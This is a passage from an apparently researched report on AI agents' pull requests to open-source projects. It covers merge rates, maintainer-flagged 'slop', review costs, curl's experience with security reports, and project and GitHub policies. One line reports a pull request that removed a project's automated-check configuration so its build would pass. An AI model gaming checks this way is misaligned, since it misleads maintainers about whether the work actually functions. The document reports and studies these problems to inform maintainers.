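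*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports a much larger gap in five projects during the first half of 2025, when 41% of agents' pull requests and 80% of people's were merged. Among pull requests that someone else had approved, 95% of agents' and 96% of people's were merged. The gap came from pull requests without such approval, where the rates were 12% for agents and 61% for people. Many people can probably merge their own changes in projects where they already have standing, which raises people's overall merge rate.

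### Why projects turned the others down

Maintainers sometimes reject correct pull requests as well as faulty ones. Watanabe and colleagues give an example of each. On one project, a reviewer complained that a Claude Code change contained hallucinations and broke the user interface. On another, the maintainers agreed that the change was technically correct, but it did not address the performance problems they cared about.

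Peralta and colleagues examined 353 rejected pull requests by hand, reading the comments, test results and closing messages. In 126 of them (36%), the agent had visibly failed, for instance because tests failed or a reviewer reported that the change did not work. Another 110 (31%) were rejected for other reasons, for instance because they were duplicates, had been replaced by a newer change, or had been opened only as a test. The remaining 117 (33%) had no visible explanation.

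Separating these causes changes the comparison between agents. Devin had a much lower merge rate than Codex, but only 24% of its sampled rejections were clear agent failures, compared with 48% of Codex's. Multiplying those shares by each agent's overall rejection rate gives clear failures in about 11% of Devin's pull requests and 14% of Codex's. Judged by merge rates alone, Devin's code would have looked far worse than Codex's, although some of either agent's unexplained rejections could also be failures.

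*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) examined only bug fixes and found that projects had rejected 1,497 of the 3,225 submitted by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, or 46.41%. The rate would have been lower if the study had included the fifth agent, Codex, whose bug fixes did best in the sample that Pinna and colleagues used.

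They then read a random sample of 306 rejected fixes. In 151 of them they found no clear reason for the rejection. The other 155 divide as follows:

- 76 had lost their relevance, including 53 that closed after a period of inactivity and 18 that another change had replaced.
- 31 had a problem with the implementation, including 17 that were incorrect or incomplete.
- 26 came from a breakdown of the agent or its service, such as a dead session or a usage limit.
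- 22 failed automated checks or broke existing functions.

The 46.41% includes fixes that nobody looked at for a week and a bot then closed, so it doesn't measure how many fixes failed to work. Inactivity can also reflect a judgement, since a maintainer who thinks a patch is poor may not reply. The reasons were difficult to determine even from the whole discussion. The two people who labelled the sample disagreed on 93 of the 306 cases, and a third person settled those.

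### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

To estimate how much slop projects receive, Raskin and colleagues looked for pull requests that maintainers themselves had called slop. Merge rates don't measure slop, because maintainers may reject careful work or merge careless work. The researchers searched 10,000 popular, mature and actively maintained GitHub projects, from each project's first pull request to the end of July 2026. Some maintainers rename pull requests they consider slop and others label them, so the researchers searched titles for "slop", "ai junk" and "ai spam", and labels for similar terms. They read all 1,959 results and removed 173 that had matched for some other reason.

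That left 1,786 pull requests in 76 projects. The earliest dates from July 2024, and there were never more than a handful a month until the second half of 2025. The count was 13 in September 2025, 50 in October, and 62 in January 2026. It peaked at 342 in May and stayed close to that level in June and July. Fourteen projects received their first flagged pull request in May.

Half of the affected projects had fewer than five flagged pull requests. Hugging Face's transformers library had 454 and click, a Python tool for building command-line programs, had 291, which together made up 42% of the total. The flagged pull requests came from 1,074 accounts, most of which sent only one, though one account sent 52.

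The flagged pull requests were mostly small. The median one changed two files and 37 lines, and two thirds linked to an issue in the project's tracker. Raskin and colleagues found that the median numbers of commits and files were the same as in 166,884 pull requests that Gousios and colleagues had studied before AI coding tools existed. A maintainer therefore can't identify slop by its size or by checking whether it links to a real issue.

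Projects merged only 11 of the 1,786 pull requests (0.6%) and closed half of the rejected ones within about six and a half hours. The low merge rate is largely a result of how the researchers found these pull requests, since maintainers seldom call a pull request "slop" if they mean to accept it, so it can't be compared with the 61% for agents' pull requests in general.

The most common reason maintainers gave for rejecting pull requests was a breach of the project's AI policy, which they cited in 141 cases. The changes made no sense to them in 122 cases, they wrote only that the pull request looked AI-generated in 117, and they saw no point in the change in 92. They identified an incorrect fix in only 64 cases and a failed build in 42. One pull request removed the configuration for a project's automated checks so that the build would pass.

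Some of these reasons have nothing to do with quality. A maintainer may flag a correct, carefully checked patch because the project bans AI-written code. Maintainers who judge by appearance can also mistake a beginner's own work for AI output, especially since only about 14% of the senders had disclosed up front that they used AI. However, Raskin and colleagues found that senders protested on only 4.1% of the pull requests, and some of them disputed the decision without denying that they had used AI.

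Maintainers often gave no reason. Raskin and colleagues write that this was true of most of the pull requests, but their detailed count lists 439 without a reason, about a quarter. Of those, 339 were in transformers and click. In the other 74 projects, maintainers left only about one in ten unexplained. Maintainers who gave no reason may have been tired of explaining, had a policy of not replying, or discussed the pull request privately.

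The 76 projects are a minimum, because projects that close slop pull requests without using one of the search terms aren't counted. The rise since 2025 is also partly due to wider use of the word "slop", since maintainers who had no name for such pull requests in 2024 could not have labelled them. But the term was already familiar by early 2026, so its spread probably explains less of the fivefold increase between January and May.

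### What a merge says about the code

A merge shows that someone with the necessary access accepted a change, and that person is often the one who submitted it. Hua checked 2,019 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in mid-2026 and found that the developers had merged 95% themselves, and that 90% had no approval from any other account. About two thirds of these developers' pull requests were in repositories they owned. A high acceptance rate may therefore include many merges by people accepting their own agents' work.

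Even a reviewed change can fail to work as intended. *Merged, Not Measured* describes tests of 30 agent-written performance fixes that projects had merged. Eighteen improved performance, but nine produced no significant gain or made the program slower. Many came with supporting tests, but in 17 of 28 cases these also passed on the unfixed code, so passing them was no evidence that the fix worked.

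The evidence on bugs is less discouraging. *Who Finishes the Job?* found more follow-up fixes after agents' changes than after people's, but fewer than 5% of the agents' merged changes needed one. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people. The agents' were about as likely or less likely to introduce bugs, though most of the differences were not statistically significant. Both comparisons exclude rejected pull requests, so they don't describe everything that agents submitted.

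A more direct way to measure quality is to ask maintainers to judge patches without knowing who wrote them. METR (2026) did this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives an AI model real issues from open source projects and runs automated tests on its fixes. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 human patches that the projects had merged. Most of the models' patches had passed the tests.

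The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although all of them had previously been merged. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or failed to fix the issue.

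This is better evidence about quality than a merge rate, but each model had only one attempt, without the chance a human contributor normally has to respond to comments. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of producing acceptable patches. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

Hua's study covers newer models. In June 2026, a US export control directive made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days, and most of its users switched to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Hua compared 297 of those developers with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 throughout. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Across five other model upgrades in 2026, the share changed by an estimated −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2).

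Hua concludes that higher benchmark scores did not lead to more finished work. The newer models may still have written better code. More than 90% of these developers' pull requests were already being merged before the upgrades, so the merge rate had little room to rise, and the developers were mostly judging their own submissions. Hua acknowledges that the estimates are too small if better models make a difference mainly when someone else reviews the work.

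In *SecProbe* (2026), a more recent benchmark of security repairs, experts found that 8 of 100 patches that passed the tests were still incomplete. They examined only patches on which two earlier ratings differed widely, so they may have missed others. The experts judged whether a patch closed a security hole, so a maintainer could still reject a complete repair for being hard to maintain.

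## The cost of reviewing what agents send

If maintainers reject nine pull requests and merge one, they have spent time on all ten, but merge rates don't measure that time. Maintainers who object to agents often object more to the time spent on review than to the risk of merging bad code.

### Review time as a shared resource

In this argument, maintainers' attention is a shared resource that anyone can use up. Sending a pull request takes almost no effort with an agent, but a person still has to review it. The sender doesn't do that work and so has no reason to send less. Maintainers also can't save time by reviewing only the good submissions, because they can't tell which ones are good without reviewing them. If all of this is true, people will keep sending pull requests until reviewers run out of time, even if every sender means to help.

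Saffron (2025), in *your vibe coded slop pr is not welcome*, warned that maintainers of projects like Discourse, the forum software he co-founded, could spend hours reviewing code that took a contributor seconds to generate. GitHub has acknowledged that contributors may get credit for a change while maintainers get only the work of maintaining it. Good contributions may also be hard to spot early. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (2026) found no significant link between the measurable features of the first version of a beginner's pull request and whether the project merged it.

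Blocking bad senders doesn't help much either. Most of the accounts that Raskin and colleagues traced sent slop only once, and a maintainer has already read it by the time she blocks the account.

### A worked example

Suppose one submission in ten is worth merging and a maintainer needs 20 minutes to judge each one. On average, she spends 200 minutes on review for each useful change. Unless that change saves the project more time than that, or is worth more than that to its users, she would have done better to ignore all ten submissions. If she could have made the same change herself in an hour, the project has lost more than two hours of her time.

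The average review time per useful change is the time per submission divided by the share of submissions worth merging. Automated screening can reduce it. If 10 of 100 submissions are good, and a filter removes 80% of the bad ones but also mistakenly removes 10% of the good ones, the maintainer reviews 9 good submissions and 18 bad ones. At 20 minutes each, this takes 540 minutes, or 60 minutes per useful change, compared with 200 minutes without the filter.

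| Share worth merging | Review time per useful change, no screening | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 minutes | 104 minutes |
| 10% | 200 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 25% | 80 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 50% | 40 minutes | 24 minutes |

The filter helps most where the submissions are worst. It also rejects one good change in ten without anybody noticing, and the bad changes that get through are probably the most convincing ones, which take the longest to review. If the remaining submissions take 30 minutes each, the 60 minutes becomes 90.

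How quickly a maintainer can reject a bad submission matters just as much. If that takes two minutes and only a good submission needs the full 20, each useful change takes 38 minutes of review, even when nine in ten submissions are bad. The argument therefore concerns plausible submissions, because obviously bad ones are annoying but quick to reject.

### Where "one in ten" comes from

The figure in the example is one person's real estimate. Open Source For You's *GitHub Weighs Pull Request Kill Switch As AI Slop Floods Open Source* attributes it to Xavier Portilla Edo, who runs cloud infrastructure at Voiceflow and belongs to the core team of Genkit, an open source toolkit for building AI applications. Danjou's *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests* also credits him, and reports his claim that one in ten AI-generated pull requests is legitimate.

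In March 2026, Jannis Leidel repeated the estimate without attributing it to anyone. He was closing Jazzband, a collective of Python projects that let everyone who joined change the code directly. In his announcement, quoted by Willison (2026), he stated "only 1 in 10" as a fact and gave it as part of the reason that such openness was no longer safe.

At the 61% merge rate that Peralta and colleagues found for agents' pull requests, maintainers would spend 33 minutes on review for each one merged, instead of 200. That rate is too high for strangers' pull requests, because it includes developers who merged their own agents' work. Portilla Edo's rate may be too low, or right only for projects like his. The true rate for unsolicited pull requests from strangers could be anywhere between the two, and it probably varies a lot between projects.

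### Merge rates in 294 projects

In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this pressure across many projects. The title compares AI contributions to a denial-of-service attack, in which somebody sends a server so many requests that it can't answer its real users. They started with discussions on Reddit, blogs and a mailing list for open source mentors. They found complaints about volume in 77 passages and about quality in 35.

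The researchers then collected 1,224,374 pull requests and 822,133 issues from 294 busy projects, covering January 2023 to December 2025. Each project had at least 5,000 stars and appeared in a directory meant to help newcomers find tasks. They excluded accounts whose names marked them as bots. This would also have excluded agents working openly under such accounts, so most of the remaining submissions were made under people's names.

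The researchers estimated what 2025 would have been like without AI. For each measure, such as the weekly share of pull requests that projects merged, they fitted a Bayesian structural time series model to the usual level and variation in 2023 and 2024, then projected it through 2025. The estimated effect is the difference between this projection, called the counterfactual, and what happened.

The projects received 6.80% more pull requests than projected, or about 520 extra a week. In relative terms, merge rates were 1.06% below the projection overall, 3.45% below it for recurring contributors and 18.18% below it for one-time contributors. One-time contributors are people who had sent a project exactly one pull request or issue. Their merge rate was about nine percentage points below the projection, which implies that projects merged about two in five of this group's pull requests instead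 of about half.

Most of the additional pull requests to review came from people who had contributed before. Across all 294 projects, recurring contributors sent about 500 more a week than projected. One-time contributors sent only about 25 more, or roughly one extra per project every three months. At Kibana, a data display program from the company Elastic, weekly pull requests rose from 364 in 2024 to 545 in 2025, an increase about a third the size of the estimated excess for all the projects combined.

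The study also has no comparison group of projects unaffected by AI, and the researchers could not see who used AI. As Afroz and colleagues acknowledge, their estimates include the effects of anything else that changed in 2025. They tested the method by running it as if the change had come in January 2024. This test showed no false effect on pull requests, which is reassuring, but it did show one on issues, so their results for issues (fewer than expected, and a smaller share completed) deserve little weight. The small effects on merge rates are also uncertain. The estimated overall fall of 1.06% is oddly smaller than the falls among both recurring and one-time contributors, probably because the researchers projected each series separately.

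The fall for one-time contributors is nearly three times the normal variation in that rate, which is much too large to dismiss in this way. The cause is less clear. Newcomers' patches may have got worse, or tired maintainers may have become quicker to refuse patches of much the same quality. Either would be consistent with a shortage of reviewing time, but only the first would mean that AI had lowered the quality of patches.

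### Security reports at curl

curl is a program and code library for moving data across the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has written about its security reports through a period when most were worthless and a later one when most were accurate. These are reports and not pull requests. Somebody claims to have found a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and a security team of seven has to work out whether it is real. When Stenberg wrote about the problem in January 2026, curl had not yet had similar trouble with pull requests.

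In 2019 curl began offering a bug bounty, a cash reward for valid reports, through the platform HackerOne. The programme paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, but the quality of the reports fell in 2025. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated in July that about 20% of the year's submissions were AI slop and that only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. He called some of the rest "human slop", though he suspected that much of it also involved AI.

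Three or four people reviewed each report, and each of them spent between half an hour and three hours on it, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours. Only one report in twenty was genuine, so the team spent between 30 and 240 hours reviewing reports for each real vulnerability. Some of Stenberg's colleagues had perhaps three hours a week for curl, and a single bogus report could use up all of that time.

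Stenberg tried to deter people from sending slop. In a statement from May 2025 that Willison reproduces, he required reporters to say whether they had used AI and promised to ban anyone who sent slop. He added that curl had never received a valid report made with AI's help. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, the question worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to AI use. Those he banned could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped a little, but not enough.

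Meanwhile, skilled researchers were using the same technology to find real vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, reports that all three vulnerabilities curl was preparing to announce had come from AI-powered tools. Of the six new reports that week, two were clearly slop and one was real.

curl ended its bounty on 31 January 2026. Stenberg explained that more than 15% of reports used to be genuine, and he hoped to remove the incentive to make things up. Money can't have been the only cause of the rise, since HackerOne's figures showed no similar rise at Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties. curl moved its reports to GitHub but could not publish the invalid ones, label slop or hold private team discussions there, so it returned to HackerOne on 1 March without the rewards. By then the number of reports had fallen sharply.

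The number of reports soon rose again, but now the reports were good. In April, Stenberg (2026) announced in *High-Quality Chaos* that the slop had stopped. According to daily.dev's summary of his post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos*, volume had doubled, 15 to 16% of reports were real vulnerabilities, and nearly all of them showed signs of AI. Curl's experience shows that people will send plenty of valid reports without payment. It can't show whether ending the bounty or better models got rid of the slop, because the two changes came within a few months of each other.

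If each report took as long to check as before, the team now spent about a third as much time checking reports for each vulnerability it confirmed. Its total workload still rose, because by late May curl was getting more than one report a day, compared with about two a week in mid-2025. Accurate reports also take longer to handle than false ones, because the team has to write a fix, find out when the flaw first appeared and publish an advisory. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, counted 18 reports in 24 hours, which would have been two months' worth two years earlier. His wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

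In July the project stopped taking vulnerability reports, except from customers with support contracts. Stenberg called the pause the "summer of bliss". The backlog the team feared didn't appear, and Stenberg (2026) reported only seven submissions in the first week of August.

People often advise Stenberg to ignore anything that involves AI. He replied in October that the flaws are real whoever finds them, and that leaving them open would betray curl's users. He had an example from September, when a researcher at Anthropic used the company's new scanning service to find one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl for years. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on the computer of somebody uploading a file to it. Dismissing a true security report is therefore worse than closing an unwanted pull request, which loses only a feature, because it leaves users exposed.

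curl signed up for the scanning service, and in November a single email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The team confirmed five, judged 36 to be ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs at all. The last was backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the hole it warned about. So 11% of the claims were right about a vulnerability, while 91% had found some real problem, mostly one that no user had ever run into. Eleven of the bugs were still waiting for a fix when Stenberg described the episode, and he was wondering whether to stay in the programme. Nothing here was slop, and curl had asked for it, but the team still had more to read than it wanted.

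### Maintainers with agents of their own

Some maintainers say that agents have cut their work. Ben Balter started WP Document Revisions, which manages documents on WordPress websites, in 2011. He had almost abandoned it by 2024, when he made four commits. In *AI made open source fun again*, Balter (2026) counts 756 commits to the project between January and early November 2026, 478 of them by his agents. He reads every change and says that review takes him minutes, whereas catching up used to take evenings. It took him four failed attempts to learn how to work with an agent.

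Balter's experience is compatible with the argument about shared review time, because he both starts the agents and reads what they produce. He spends his own time reviewing every change he asks for, and can stop when the reading is no longer worth it. A stranger who uses the same agent to send changes to his project doesn't have that reason to stop, because Balter does the reviewing.

Outside submissions can also improve. Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building text terminals into other programs, and estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he gets involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he writes that early AI fixes hid symptoms and misunderstood the cause. He once came across a copy of his project in which somebody's agent had tried to fix all of his open issues, and found nothing in it worth merging. Over the past year,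 the patches have mostly been "in the right ballpark". He is grateful that people who would once have sent a complaint now send a detailed pull request.

Before he reads a patch line by line, he runs it past AI reviewers from two companies, which find design flaws and side effects that would take him hours to trace. He passes these on to the contributor, or fixes the patch himself if the contributor has vanished. In the worked example's terms, more submissions are worth merging and each takes less time to judge. If half were good and each took ten minutes, he would spend only 20 minutes reviewing for each useful change. He pays for the AI reviewers himself, and he acknowledges that a large project with a few overstretched maintainers is in a harder position. Some people also still paste his comments into a chatbot and send back the output.

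Open source practitioners disagree about whether AI should do the first sorting. Afroz and colleagues asked 229 of them which measures they would be likely to adopt. About 73% chose stricter automated tests, and 48% chose AI reviewers as a first filter. One maintainer they interviewed objected that language models are very poor at detecting other language models. That is a fair objection to using them to guess who wrote a patch, but de Icaza uses them to find out what is wrong with it.

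AI reviewers can also give maintainers more to read. Stenberg says that the ones curl uses on pull requests often find one or two more problems after the human reviewers have finished, which improves the code but doesn't reduce the human reviewers' work. In May, a scan of curl with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the team spent hours reviewing them and accepted only one.

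Nicholas Tindle, an engineer at AutoGPT, which builds AI agents, is more cheerful. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* quotes him describing agents' pull requests as "somebody else paying for your compute". That is true, but compute is now cheap. Suppose a maintainer can describe a problem to her own agent in ten minutes and check the result in 20. A stranger's patch for the same problem can then save her at most 30 minutes. If each review takes 20 minutes, two out of three such patches must be good for her to break even. As agents improve, the patch itself becomes less valuable to her. She may still not know that the problem exists, and de Icaza considers finding this out the best thing about the pull requests he receives. But she could also learn it from a short issue, which would take less time to read.

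### Beginners' tasks

Many projects label small, well-described tasks as "good first issues" and leave them for beginners. Maintainers often lose time on these tasks, as Shambaugh did when he wrote up the matplotlib speed-up, but they hope a few beginners will stay. Balter's project survived because one beginner stayed. Neil James, a stranger, reported a bug in the plugin's sidebar in 2017. He has since made more than a thousand contributions and kept the plugin going through most of the years when Balter was doing very little.

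Small, well-described tasks are also ideal for an agent. On the mailing list that Afroz and colleagues studied, mentors said contributors were "gobbling up" the simplest issues. One project had stopped assigning issues, and another had blocked contributors for the first time in ten years. Teaching had also become harder, because mentors used to see from a beginner's mistakes what the beginner had misunderstood, and AI-written code hides that. One mentor who used to enjoy reviewing first attempts said it now felt like checking robots' code for free.

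*A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* found that the merge rate for newcomers' pull requests on good first issues held steady for two years, then fell from 61.9% to 42.2%. In the fourth year, projects also labelled a much smaller share of their issues for beginners, although newcomers took up the labelled ones as steadily as before. The timing fits the spread of AI tools, but the study describes the connection as anecdotal, and the decline varied greatly between projects.

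The one-time contributors whose merge rate fell by 18% also include genuine beginners. If a maintainer mistakes a careful first attempt for AI output, a beginner with no record in the project has little evidence to persuade her otherwise. Afroz and colleagues worry that the damage will take years to show, because a project can run well on its current maintainers long after it stops gaining new ones. Their data covers a single year of heavy AI use, which is too short to test this.

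AI also lets some people contribute fixes who could not have done so before. Several years ago, most SwiftTerm users who hit a bug could only report it, because the code was too hard to learn. Now some of them send a fix. They have learned less about the code than James had to, and de Icaza doesn't say how many contribute again.

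## What projects and platforms allow

Maintainers who can't review everything can decide in advance what they will look at. Some refuse AI-written changes, others accept them on conditions, and a few have stopped taking pull requests from outsiders. Most projects have no written rule about AI, and most existing rules allow its use.

### How many projects have rules

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, looked for rules about AI in the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories that met a minimum level of activity. They searched contribution guides for terms such as "LLM" and "AI agents", looked for separate files with names like AI_POLICY.md, and manually removed matches unrelated to contributors. They found rules in 118 repositories, or about 12%.

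In *We Permit the Use of AI, but ...*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) then covered 2,000 repositories and also searched the files that give instructions to coding agents. They found rules in 245 repositories, again about 12%, and added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, such as the Apache Software Foundation. The percentages below are shares of the policies, not of all projects.

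| | Hora and Robbes | Hora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories searched | 1,000 | 2,000, plus 36 chosen projects and organisations |
| Policies found | 118 | 281 |
| Allow AI-written code | 78% | 83.3% |
| Oppose it | 22% (discourage) | 14.9% (forbid) |
| Require disclosure | 51% | 48.8% |
| Require a person to review or understand the work | 74% | 67.3% |

Hora and colleagues see no sign in these figures that projects are becoming more restrictive, but the comparison is rough. The earlier survey counted policies that discouraged AI, while the later one counted only those that forbade it. The later survey also included less popular repositories and some that the researchers picked because they were well known.

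Maintainers restrict AI more strictly in discussions than in code. In the larger survey, 28% of policies ban AI in comments and discussions, twice the share that permit it. A contributor may therefore be allowed to submit a patch written by an agent but have to explain it in her own words. More than two thirds of the policies give no guidance on using AI for issues, bug reports or security reports, and the rest are almost evenly split.

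Nearly all of these rules are new. Hora and colleagues found 92 separate AI policy files among the 10,000 most popular repositories, and 84 of them dated from 2026. Maintainers had already revised about half of the files, often to tighten quality checks or clarify what contributors must disclose. Two revisions ban AI on issues that are labelled as easy and come with instructions, the kind of task Shambaugh had reserved for a beginner. NetBox, a tool for tracking network equipment, instead replaced its ban with guidance for agents. RedMonk's *Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* (2026), a directory of organisations' policies, also shows that adoption has sped up since 2023.

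In *To Ban or not to Ban?*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied why projects choose different rules on AI. They took the 800 most-starred repositories, excluded those without software, and found 37 projects with explicit AI rules. They found 30 more by following links from those rules to other projects' policies. Because they selected projects that had rules, their sample can't show how common such rules are.

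In February 2026, 14 of the 67 projects regarded AI-written work as a risk that no amount of review could remove. Another 40 accepted it under special conditions, and 13 applied their ordinary standards whatever tools the contributor had used. curl, one of the 13, gives contributors the same duties "independent if AI is used or not". These counts classify each project by its main reasoning, which took some judgement because 23 projects mixed these approaches.

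### Bans on AI-written code

QEMU is a program that imitates one kind of computer on another. Under QEMU's *Code provenance* rules, maintainers "DECLINE any contributions which are believed to include or derive from AI generated content". Contributors may still use AI for research or debugging if none of its output goes into the patch.

QEMU bans AI-generated code for legal reasons. Contributors have to certify that they have the right to submit their code. Language models are trained on code under many licences, some of them incompatible with QEMU's, and the copyright status of their output is unsettled. QEMU's maintainers therefore didn't see how anyone could certify code written by a model.

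QEMU's ban was still in force in May 2026, when Paolo Bonzini's patch *docs/devel* (2026) proposed replacing it with limited permission. Contributors could use AI for mechanical changes, documentation, tests, and bug fixes of up to 20 lines, but would need to approach a maintainer before sending any other AI-assisted work. Bonzini argued that better tools had made a total ban harder to justify and that projects accepting AI-assisted code had not run into serious legal trouble. He still thought a model might reproduce copyrighted code, so he limited AI use to changes that QEMU could easily remove.

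Another QEMU developer, Peter Maydell, objected to letting individual maintainers make exceptions. He argued that exceptions make sense if the policy is meant to save reviewers' time, since reviewers can decide how to spend their own. But one maintainer's consent does not help if the policy is meant to limit how much code the project might later have to remove. Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer can judge when code is so specific to QEMU that it is very unlikely to be a copy.

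The developers also disagreed about documentation. Maydell pointed out that code at least has to compile and pass tests, while only human readers can catch mistakes in a manual. Tsirkin valued AI's help for people whose first language isn't English. They were still discussing the proposal when Alex Bennée posted *AI policy update, AGENTS.md and associated skills*, a larger set of changes that included an instruction file for agents.

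In February 2026, the operating system NetBSD also had a ban based on the origin of the code. Yang and colleagues quote its rule that such code "is presumed to be tainted code". Nobody may commit it without prior written approval from the core group, which runs the project.

The Zig programming language's policy in August 2026 was "No LLM-generated content, whether it be code or prose", according to Hora and colleagues. Zig had also moved from GitHub to another host, Codeberg, where its maintainers expected fewer violations because GitHub had promoted its AI tools so heavily. They had complained that one of these tools expanded a user's simple bug description into several paragraphs and added false information.

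Some maintainers ban AI-written code because it makes more work for them. In the forum discussion *A compact for responsible use of AI tools*, the maintainer of GHCup, an installer for the Haskell programming language, says that AI-generated commits would take longer to review and deserve less trust. Contributors to GHCup may still use AI to explore the code or experiment.

### Acceptance on conditions

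Ghostty, a terminal program, accepts AI-assisted work under what its maintainers call strict rules. Hora and Robbes report that "All AI usage in any form must be disclosed", and that contributors must fully understand the code and be able to explain, without AI, what a change does and how it affects the rest of the program. Contributors may draft issues with AI but must check and shorten the text themselves.

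Kubernetes, which runs software across large groups of machines, has similar conditions. According to its *Open source maintainership in the age of AI* (June 2026), contributors must disclose their use of AI, test the result and answer reviewers themselves. Maintainers will close a pull request if the contributor can't personally explain what AI helped to write. The project adopted a policy partly because arguments about AI had taken over many pull request discussions.

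A few projects ask for much less. Contributors to gemini-voyager don't have to understand every line their agent wrote. Plate, a toolkit for building text editors, welcomes AI-written pull requests and gives agents instructions for replying to automated reviewers.

Projects that allow AI tools often exclude agents that work alone. The maintainers of rust-analyzer, which helps people write Rust code, allow AI tools but refuse issues and pull requests from autonomous agents. Hora and colleagues counted only 26 explicit bans of this kind across the 281 policies. But 189 policies require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing the change, testing it or being able to explain it. In practice, this excludes agents whose operators don't look at their work.

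### Closure to outsiders

tldraw, a library for building drawing tools, was "not accepting pull requests from external contributors" in February 2026 and closed them automatically. Its maintainers described this as "a temporary policy until GitHub provides better tools for managing contributions", as Yang and colleagues report.

PocketBase, which stores data and user accounts for small applications, stopped accepting pull requests from outsiders in August, citing "recent LLM spam". Under its policy, "only existing collaborators can open a PR". Outsiders could still open an issue or discussion with a link to their own modified copy, so the maintainers could learn about a problem and look at a possible fix without managing a queue of pull requests.

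A project that stops accepting outside contributions doesn't have to work out who used AI, but it also turns away people who wrote their code without AI. Hora and colleagues found only three policies under which a project had stopped accepting pull requests.

### How maintainers enforce the rules

Many contributors first see a project's rules in the template that appears when they open a pull request. Some templates contain a box to tick about AI use, and others ask for evidence. Kornia, a computer vision library, requires anyone who changes how it works to paste in the results of tests they ran on their own machine. They must also point to an existing library that does the same thing, so that a reviewer can compare the two. An agent can fill in a template too, so a request for evidence is most useful when the reviewer can check the answer quickly.

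Maintainers can also write instructions for agents, usually in a file called AGENTS.md that many coding agents read before they start work. The file for JabRef, a reference manager, forbids agents from writing entire pull requests or automating their submission. The contributing guide for llama.cpp, software that runs language models on ordinary computers, tells unsupervised agents to stop and remove the project from their list of targets. The maintainers of DSPy, a toolkit for building programs around language models, ask agents to have their user submit the contribution.

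Once a pull request has arrived, the usual response is to close it. Hora and colleagues found 188 countermeasures against slop in the policies. Of these, 91 were closing pull requests with little or no review, and 39 were banning the people who sent them. When the maintainers of Vitest, a testing tool, suspect that an agent sent a pull request, they label it "maybe automated", and it closes after three days unless a real person responds. Kubernetes automatically flags a pull request if it names an AI as a co-author, because an AI can't sign the project's licence agreement.

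Ghostty goes further and puts people who send obvious slop on a public list. Those people can't contribute to Ghostty again, and other projects may use the list too. A beginner whom one maintainer mistakes for a careless AI user could therefore lose access to several projects.

A rule can save time even if many contributors ignore it, because a maintainer can cite it and close a pull request without a technical review. Shambaugh closed the matplotlib speed-up this way. Raskin and colleagues found that breaking the AI policy was the most common reason maintainers gave for rejecting slop.

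### GitHub's limits on pull requests

GitHub has given maintainers several new ways to limit submissions in 2026. GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) describes settings released in February that let a project turn off pull requests or allow only collaborators to open them. Collaborators are people with write access, who can change the project's files directly. Under the second setting, everyone else can still read and comment on pull requests.

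In June GitHub added a cap on how many pull requests a person without write access can have open in a project at once. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust, according to GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026). Pull requests that an agent opens for somebody count towards that person's limit. By the end of the month, projects could also reserve the issue tracker for collaborators, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026). Since August, an organisation has been able to set one cap for all its projects, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026).

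Maintainers can cap each user's open pull requests at any number from 1 to 1,000. Choinière (2026) told fellow maintainers of the mapping software GRASS in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user* that he had exempted no one, so the cap would still apply if someone took over a trusted contributor's account. He would exempt people only if the limit got in their way.

GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* presents the limits as a response to growth. Developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by mid-2026. The limits are meant to make contributors choose which of their changes most deserve review before a maintainer sees any. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT says the limits have made his team want to review pull requests again. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs and Linux computers, had trouble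 with enthusiastic people who sent many nearly identical changes.

These benefits are plausible, but GitHub gives no figures for how much the cap reduced submissions or review time. The reduction could be modest, judging by the slop that Raskin and colleagues traced. Those 1,786 pull requests came from 1,074 accounts, so a cap of one open pull request per account would have blocked at most 712 of them, or 40%. It would have blocked that many only if each account had sent all its pull requests to one project and the earlier ones were still open. Maintainers closed many within hours, which would have let the sender open another.

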